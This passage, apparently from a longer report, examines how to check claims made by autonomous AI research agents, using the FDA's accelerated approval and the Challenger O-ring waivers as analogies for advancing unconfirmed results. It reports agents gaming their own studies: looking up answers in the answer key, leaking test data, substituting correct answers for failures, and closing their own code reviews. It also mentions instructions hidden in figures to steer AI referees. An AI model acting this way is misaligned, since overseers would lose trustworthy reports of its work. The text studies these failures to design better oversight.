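| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
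|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Only the best test result reported | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. It did much better with logs and code, but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Among 1,000 projects, 100 of them faulty, it would catch 78 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 270 others. Some of the faults were artificial, because Luo and colleagues inserted leaks and metric misuse by hand when the systems did not produce enough of them.

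Newer auditors do much better. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) planted false claims in the records of its own research system. An auditing agent with access to the full record reached an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. In a study, human reviewers who could question such an agent reported planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. Publishing the code may therefore not help much if nobody has the time or the tools to read it.

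The auditor also found that the system had at one point gained access to test data while developing a model. Because Queen and colleagues had saved the state of the project at every step, they could identify the round in which this happened, go back to an earlier version, block the access and repeat the work.

### The society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their co-authors posted on November 19, 2026, contains the largest comparison of referees who read with referees who run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 35 human-run laboratories that let 936 agents work for 12 weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced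 every finding they tested.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, whose referees at first read only the text of each draft. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, these referees caught the flaw in 11. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. If half of all drafts had the flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the probability that a draft was flawed from 50% to only 52%. The agent that edited the journal concluded that they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Such referees would give a writing agent no reason to label a pilot honestly, since they would criticize the draft the same way if it hid the weakness.

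Text-only referees are also vulnerable to instructions that authors hide in a figure to steer an AI reviewer toward a favorable verdict. Torres (2026) mentions this weakness in *No. 036*, in connection with cases reported by Retraction Watch. A program that only recomputes numbers would be unaffected by such instructions.

When the referees stopped working because their API credits had run out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

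- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

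A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An approver who acted only on major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned the conclusion, and one who downgraded a study for every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time. SIBYL's rule that each objection must become a task or a boundary on the claim makes sense here, and a script is often the task that takes the least work.

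The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. Of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented the lack of a significant difference as proof that no effect existed. Suppose two methods each answer 200 questions, and one scores 72% and the other 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +11 points. The data are therefore compatible with no effect but also with a ten-point improvement, so reporting the result honestly means giving the interval.

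None of the five checks reliably catches this error. The numbers are in the right files, the code is correct, and repeating the same small experiment will probably give another null result. The approver therefore has to compare the wording of the claim with what the experiment could have detected. Some agents made an even simpler mistake and plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a server, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

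Many agents did catch their own mistakes. The first laboratory had 62 agents, and 20 of them posted a total of 32 public corrections to claims they had not yet published, often within hours. Agents there also cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Of all the studies, 22.6% reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of the psychology Registered Reports that Scheel and colleagues counted. The agents evidently did not need a positive result to write a paper, but the lower rate doesn't show that they were more honest, because they may have tested worse ideas.

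### New seeds, new data and new code

Rerunning the original code is a useful check on the records, but it can't confirm a result. The reviewer in Fujimura's system, for example, reruns each study from its records. If it gets the same numbers, the records are probably complete, but the finding could still be due to chance, because running the same code with the same seed and data reproduces any chance effects in the original run.

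New seeds and new data also remove different kinds of luck. Suppose an agent compares five methods on 1,000 test questions, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.7 points above the true accuracy on average. Testing the winner on 1,000 new questions will remove this advantage, but retraining it with a new seed won't if the method happens to suit the original questions. The winners chosen by the AI Scientist-v2 would need to be tested on new data for this reason.

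A result that recurs this way can become confirmed, provided someone specified the test beforehand. It can still be wrong if the code has a bug. A scoring program that counts blank answers as correct will do so on every seed and every dataset. Someone who writes a second program from the description of the method, without looking at the first, is unlikely to make the same mistake.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research system that uses this check. In its first autonomous run, the system chose an open problem in which the goal is to find as large a code, or set of binary words, as possible. The agent that prepared the task took the record to be 215 words, from a 2026 paper. An auditing agent found that a public leaderboard already listed codes of up to 223 words. It downloaded the largest one and verified it with the task's own program and another it had written. The two programs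 agreed, so the scoring was sound, but the 215-word record was out of date. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a public code and reported it as a new record. After the correction, the system found no code larger than 223 words and reported no new result.

A second program does not help if both programs use the same wrong definition of success. *Infinity Machine* reports that in another run, on sorting networks, every check missed a reversed score. Somebody has to compare the definition with the project's original question, which a person can often do in a few minutes.

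### Evidence that should exist

A reviewer can examine every file in a project and still not notice that one is missing. Suppose the plan called for 24 training runs, four of them crashed, and the paper reports the average of the other 20. Nothing in the 20 results looks wrong, but if the four runs crashed because the method is unstable, the average makes the method look better than it is. Waks and Glocker therefore list the expected runs in their study contracts and require each one to be accounted for, even if it failed.

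Waks and Glocker illustrated the problem with eight pairs of study packages. One package in each pair was sound and the other had a planted fault. An ordinary program that compared the packages with the approved plans caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. They also showed each package separately to 18 language models, which flagged a fault in 104 of their 144 verdicts on the faulty packages.

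The models caught contradictions much more often than omissions. At least 16 of the 18 models flagged each of the six faults that left a contradiction in the package, such as two methods with different training budgets or a broad claim beside evidence from a single site. The other two faults were omissions. Only two models noticed that the package did not say how the data had been split, and only one noticed that a results file was missing.

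The comparison between the program, which scored 8 out of 8, and the language models, which scored 104 out of 144, was unequal, so it doesn't show that rules are better than models. The program had the approved plan and applied a rule written for each package's particular fault. The models had neither the plan nor the rules, and they had instructions to abstain if a package contained too little information. They abstained in 32 of the remaining 40 cases, and the other eight were technical failures. No model called a faulty package sound. In the case of the missing file, abstaining was arguably correct, since another plan might have made that file optional. Waks and Glocker acknowledge all this and propose a test in which both sides have the same information.

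The exercise does support giving the approved plan to whoever checks a claim, whether a person, a program or a model. The teams that checked preregistered psychology studies needed the plans for the same reason.

### When the checker makes the author's mistakes

According to Ding and colleagues, the reviewer in a paper-writing system usually comes from the same model family as the author. If that family tends to misread non-significant results, the reviewer will probably approve the author's error. Maier reports that the 936 agents shared blind spots for this reason. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein-design competition, where a team assigned one agent to review the others' work. This helped, but the reviewer shared assumptions with them.

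Using a different model as the judge is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't ensure a correct verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers, which GPT-6 Astra had judged originally. Claude passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, but only five papers passed both. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded a paper, so the difference wasn't random noise. Claude was most lenient toward papers by Anthropic's own models, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The two judges also had different software and file access, and nobody checked which was right in the disputed cases.

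A reviewer's general strictness sometimes matters more than whose work it is judging. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three coding agents score the same 117 papers. Codex gave an average of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code scored all three agents' papers generously, but gave its own lower scores than the other two agents' papers. Changing the reviewing model can therefore make a fixed threshold, such as SIBYL's review score of 8.0, easier or harder to reach.

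Agreement between different models can mislead too. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a system for climate research in which several models review an agent's code. When two reviewers made the same false criticism, the agent deferred to them and changed correct code, introducing errors that the review was supposed to prevent. In four of the system's case studies, the agent acknowledged a criticism that required a code change but closed the session without submitting the corrected version for another review, in effect approving its own correction.

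Software could prevent the second problem by letting only the reviewers close a review. The first is harder to prevent, but the guest editor's method would help. Testing a criticism with a script before changing the code can show that the criticism is wrong. A language model may also write that script, but the script's output is easier to check than the model's opinion. For the most important claims, I would combine checkers that are likely to fail in different ways: an ordinary program to trace the numbers, a model from another family to read and run the code, and a person to compare the claim with the plan.

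## Letting unconfirmed work go ahead with its risks stated

Many projects would stall if they had to wait for every check of their evidence, so Wang and colleagues let SIBYL's supervisor advance unconfirmed work "only with scoped risks". They don't define what a scoped risk must contain. Drug regulators have had to define it, because patients take the unconfirmed drugs. Their experience since 1992 is a good guide to which conditions work and which ones people ignore.

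### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials have shown that it helps patients live longer, function better or feel better. FDA's *Project Confirm* traces a faster route, called accelerated approval, to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when many patients would have died before such trials finished. It works like this:

1. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this may be how often tumors shrink.
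2. The FDA approves the drug for one specific use, in a serious condition with few good treatments.
3. The company must run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval. If it fails, or the company never runs it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

This is advancement without an upgrade. Doctors may prescribe the drug, while the claim that it helps patients is still preliminary.

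Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that a surrogate can correlate with the benefit in most patients and still fail to predict what happens when a drug changes it, and that it doesn't measure harm. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumor growth, but later trials found no gain in survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment. Machine-learning pilots rely on surrogates too. SIBYL's image-augmentation pilot used accuracy after 10 epochs as a surrogate for accuracy after full training.

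The last step can take years, as it did for Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial with 463 women, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff (*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Fewer of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, and the FDA thought this would probably mean healthier babies. The required second trial did not show that the drug reduced illness or death among newborns, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2023). In October 2020, FDA staff concluded that the evidence didn't show Makena worked and proposed withdrawing the approval. The company asked for a hearing, which the FDA held two years later, and Makena stayed on sale for two and a half years after the proposal, until the approval ended in April 2023.

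### How often the confirmation arrives

Most accelerated approvals end better than Makena's. Two recent counts are *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the program, and Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which leaves out vaccines and gene and cell therapies.

| Counted by | Approvals | Confirmed | Still unconfirmed | Withdrawn |
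|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, from 1992 to 2024 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Ronnebaum | 291, from 1992 to 2025 | 60% | 26% | 14% |

In both counts, about 81% of the approvals with a final outcome were confirmed. The rate for pilots in a paper-writing system could be much lower, because a drug gets this approval only after laboratory work, trials in patients and a review by FDA scientists. A supervisor should therefore count how many of the results it lets go ahead eventually pass their tests.

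Confirmation sometimes doesn't show that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed the disease. A third of those that went on to full approval had failed to show longer survival or better quality of life. Some required trials don't look for such a benefit. FDA's *Ongoing*, a public list of unconfirmed cancer approvals, includes a drug for a rare type of pancreatic cancer. The drug's required trial measures how often tumors shrink, and how long the shrinkage lasts, in at least 50 patients. This trial amounts to a larger pilot, though a randomized trial may be impractical for so rare a disease.

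Many confirmatory trials are late. RAPS's *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* reports that 54% of 177 trials for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021 missed their due dates. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. In mid-2026, the FDA's list still included Folotyn, a lymphoma drug approved in September 2009. Trials are delayed partly because fewer patients join once they can get the drug by prescription, and partly because the company has less reason to hurry when it is already selling the drug.

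Congress responded in late 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The law also requires companies to report their progress every 180 days and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawal. When the maker of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, contested its withdrawal, the new procedure took seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena. But the FDA had already become stricter before the law passed. FDA's *Withdrawn*, its list of cancer approvals that have ended, includes none that ended from 2014 to 2019, 16 from 2020 to 2022, and nine in the following two years.

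Companies rarely appeal a withdrawal, and Ronnebaum's poster reports only three cases. It also reports that in about a quarter of the 37 withdrawals with published details, nobody had run the required trial.

One of the latest withdrawals involved Zepzelca, which the FDA approved in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy, based on how often tumors shrank. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that median survival in the confirmatory trial was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew this use on September 30, 2026, more than five years after confirmatory results were originally due. It kept a separate approval, which had its own trial, for Zepzelca combined with another drug. Similarly, a claim ledger lets a supervisor stop one use of a result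 without stopping the whole project.

Accelerated approval has caused the most trouble when the FDA used it to approve a drug that had fallen short of full approval. In November 2020, its advisers voted against approving Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because there wasn't enough evidence that it helped patients. In June 2021, the FDA gave it accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, and three of the advisers resigned. A supervisor could make the same mistake by relabeling a failed full experiment as a promising pilot.

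The European Union's equivalent, conditional marketing authorization, lets regulators accept less complete data than usual if the drug fills an unmet need, its benefits seem to outweigh its risks, and the company is likely to supply the missing data. It doesn't require a surrogate endpoint. The authorization expires after a year unless regulators renew it. In the United States, an approval lasts until somebody ends it, so delay favors the company. But an expiry date doesn't always lead to a faster decision. After Blenrep, another myeloma drug, failed its confirmatory trial, its US approval ended in February 2023, months before European regulators recommended against renewal.

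The FDA accepts this uncertainty because patients with fatal diseases can't wait years. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life by 2022. Few machine-learning results are so urgent. If the deciding test would take only an afternoon, a supervisor should usually wait for it.

### O-rings and routine waivers

People can also state a risk openly and gradually stop treating it as one. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. NASA had known about damage to such rings for more than four years.

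The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated and concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and the flights continued. The damage later got worse. In April 1985 a main ring failed to seal, and the gas reached its backup. Managers then made the problem a formal launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until somebody resolved it, but they waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

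The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind these decisions. After one flight, officials noted that gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius, whereas in a test a ring had failed only when cut through a full radius. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others.

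The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that managers knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. In her account, they noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each safe return made the risk easier to accept the next time, and damage that had surprised them in 1981 came to be expected. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Other writers put more blame on schedule pressure and individual managers, but in all of these accounts NASA had a written record of the risk.

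The waivers had no firm limit on the conditions they covered. Rubber hardens in the cold, and the rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or lower, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Managers overruled them, even though the forecast was below freezing. A waiver that covered only temperatures already flown would have prevented Challenger from launching that morning.

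A research supervisor could fall into the same habit. If a project builds on an unconfirmed result for five rounds and gets good reviews, the result may start to seem established even though nobody has tested it.

### SIBYL's weight-decay project

SIBYL's project to adjust weight decay automatically during training showed signs of this habit before it corrected itself. The system's records listed missing evidence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as a recurring problem for at least seven iterations. Only six of 12 comparisons passed a test of whether two methods performed about equally well. The project continued, and its review scores fluctuated between 5 and 7 out of 10.

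At iteration 13, SIBYL stopped treating the problems as caveats to add to the text and made them blockers that the project had to deal with before it could advance.

| Problem at iteration 13 | Outcome at iteration 14 |
|---|---|
| The controller that adjusts weight decay was unstable | Repaired; it passed all nine stability tests |
| The paper's numbers disagreed with the raw logs | SIBYL checked them against the logs |
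| Controls were corrupted, and drafts had hidden negative results | SIBYL audited both |
| The main claim was too broad | Narrowed to a three-tier classification |
| One hypothesis lacked support | Dropped as a supported claim |
| Training budgets on ImageNet were not comparable | Unresolved and kept on record |

The supervisor then let the project advance with the narrower claim. The plan for the next stage had 14 tasks, including ImageNet runs with matched budgets. Until those runs finish, the paper should not say which method is better on ImageNet, because a higher score may be due to a larger budget.

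This was a sensible decision, although the nine tests checked only that the controller was stable, not that it improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report no deadline for the matched runs. After seven iterations without adequate ImageNet evidence, the supervisor had good reason to set one.

### Waivers that narrow the claim

Waks and Glocker propose study contracts in which every piece of required evidence has a waiver policy that determines what can happen if the evidence is missing.

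| Policy | If the evidence is missing | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The claim has to wait | Yes |
| Scope-reducing | A narrower claim may go ahead | Yes |
| Permitted under conditions | A human could waive the requirement if stated conditions held | No |

Suppose researchers test a program for reading X-rays on a benchmark from one hospital, and the planned test at a second hospital never happens. A scope-reducing waiver would allow a claim about the benchmark but not one about hospitals in general. Waks and Glocker have not yet created a language for writing the conditions of the third type, so their software treats any such requirement as unresolved, which is a safe default. NASA's waivers show what can happen when people grant exceptions without writing down firm conditions.

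Scope-reducing waivers seem best suited to research because each one leaves a team with less to claim. But they could encourage trivial work, since an agent that earns credit for every permitted claim might propose studies so narrow that they can hardly fail. Waks and Glocker suggest testing for this by fixing a substantial claim in advance and recording how often agents narrow or abandon it.

Study contracts let only authenticated humans waive requirements, so an AI supervisor like SIBYL's could advance a project while a requirement was still open, but could not remove the requirement.

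### What a risk statement should contain

These cases suggest seven parts for a usable risk statement:

- the claim as the evidence now supports it, including its scope and uncertainty
- the evidence that is still missing
- what could be wrong with the result
- the wording and uses that are allowed for now, and those that are not
- the test that will decide the matter, and what counts as passing
- an owner, meaning a named person or agent who must get the test done
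- an expiry date, when the permission ends

The FDA's public list of unconfirmed cancer approvals already gives each drug's permitted use, the required trial and the original due date. But missing that date has no automatic effect, which is why the drug Folotyn could stay on the list for so long.

*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a related failure. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, through the ordinary route. Agency experts had objected, partly because the company had provided limited safety data, so the FDA required a long safety study after approval. By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was supposed to examine.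 The FDA had stated the risk and made the company responsible for the study, but patients kept receiving the drug while the study fell behind.

An expiry date therefore needs a consequence that takes effect automatically. When the date passes, software could return the project to its previous stage and pause any experiment that depends on the result. The supervisor could still renew the permission, but would have to give a reason and show that the test had made progress. Someone other than the owner should judge the outcome, as with an upgrade.

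### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent has tried four new augmentation recipes for training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and recipe A did best. The agent trained the network with recipe A and with the standard recipe, using the same three random seeds for both, and scored each run on 5,000 images held out from training. Recipe A scored 2.0 percentage points higher on average, and the standard deviation (SD) of the three per-seed gains was 1.2 points.

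With three seeds, the 95% interval is 2.0 ± 4.30 × 1.2/√3, or about −1.0 to 5.0. (The factor 4.30 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of seeds.) The supervisor could write this decision:

```
Decision, 1 March:    Advance to a confirmatory run.
                      The claim's status stays "pilot".
Claim now supported:  In a pilot with 3 seeds, recipe A scored 2.0
                      points above the standard recipe (95% interval
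                      -1.0 to 5.0) with ResNet18 on 5,000 held-out
                      CIFAR-10 images.
Missing evidence:     New seeds, scored on images that no earlier
                      run has used.
What could be wrong:  A was the best of 4 recipes, so luck may have
                      raised its score. The true gain may be zero
                      or negative.
Allowed for now:      "In a three-seed pilot, recipe A scored 2.0
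                      points higher (95% interval -1.0 to 5.0)."
                      Other experiments may use A if they also run
                      the standard recipe.
Not allowed:          "Recipe A improves accuracy."
                      Any mention of A in a title or abstract.
Deciding test:        10 new seeds with both recipes, scored on the
                      10,000 official test images. A passes if the
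                      95% interval for the mean gain is above zero.
                      No extra seeds after the results are known.
Owner:                Experimenter 2
Expires:              15 March. Work that uses A then stops.
```

If the true SD is 1.2, ten seeds will have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. But the SD was estimated from only three seeds, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5. A larger SD would make an inconclusive test more likely.

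The ten new seeds give an average gain of 1.1 points, again with an SD of 1.2. The factor is now 2.26, so the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 2.0, and recipe A passes. The supervisor passes the result to the human approver, who completes the other checks and upgrades the claim to this:

"With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, recipe A improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over the standard recipe (10 seeds, 95% interval 0.2 to 2.0)."

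The upgraded result covers only one network, one dataset and one training setup, so the paper still can't say that recipe A improves image recognition in general. The true gain may be as small as 0.2 points, which might not justify any extra computing time. The interval reflects differences between seeds but not the choice of test images, so it is slightly too narrow for a claim about new photographs. The paper may report the pilot's 2.0 points as history but not as the size of the effect. Averaging all 13 seeds would give 1.3 points, but that average would include the three pilot runs that made recipe A look promising.

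If the ten seeds had instead given an average gain of 0.6 points with the same SD, the interval would have been about −0.3 to 1.5, and the claim would have stayed unconfirmed. The paper could report that outcome, but not that recipe A has no effect. Without the ban on extra seeds, the owner could add ten at a time and stop at the first pass, which would give a useless recipe about a 7% chance of passing within five attempts, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

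### Whether anyone heeds the caveats

One objection is that risk statements will turn into boilerplate. The labels of drugs with accelerated approval have long carried nearly the same warning that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. Doctors learn little about a particular drug from a warning that applies to all such drugs. The FDA now requires the label's section on approved uses to describe the uncertainties about the drug's benefits. Language models could make the problem worse, since they can write any number of plausible caveats and fill in every field of a form.

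A supervisor can spot boilerplate by asking whether a caveat would fit another project just as well. "More seeds would be desirable" fits almost any pilot, but an approver can check a specific caveat such as "A was the best of 4 recipes". Even if nobody reads the caveats, software can enforce other parts of the statement by searching drafts for forbidden wording and ending the permission on March 15. It can also display how often the supervisor has renewed a permission, which might make repeated renewals feel less routine. Limiting the number of open statements would help too, because a supervisor with 200 of them will probably approve most renewals without thinking.

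Caveats are harder to keep attached after publication because other authors often drop them when they cite a result. The FDA has an advantage because withdrawing an approval changes what a company may sell, regardless of what doctors have read. Readers also sometimes follow such updates, as in studies cited in Ronnebaum's poster, where cancer doctors and guideline writers responded quickly to failed confirmatory trials. A paper-writing system has similar power only over its own projects, where it can find every draft and experiment that uses a result.

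The rules should therefore be stricter for work that leaves the system. An unconfirmed result can support further experiments inside the system, but it should appear outside only in a paper that calls the work a pilot in the title and in the sentence that states the result. A caveat in a separate limitations section is easier to overlook. If the deciding test takes a few days, as it would for recipe A, the supervisor should hold the paper until the test is done. If the test would take years or needs equipment the team doesn't have, publishing the labeled pilot is better, because another group may be able to run the test.
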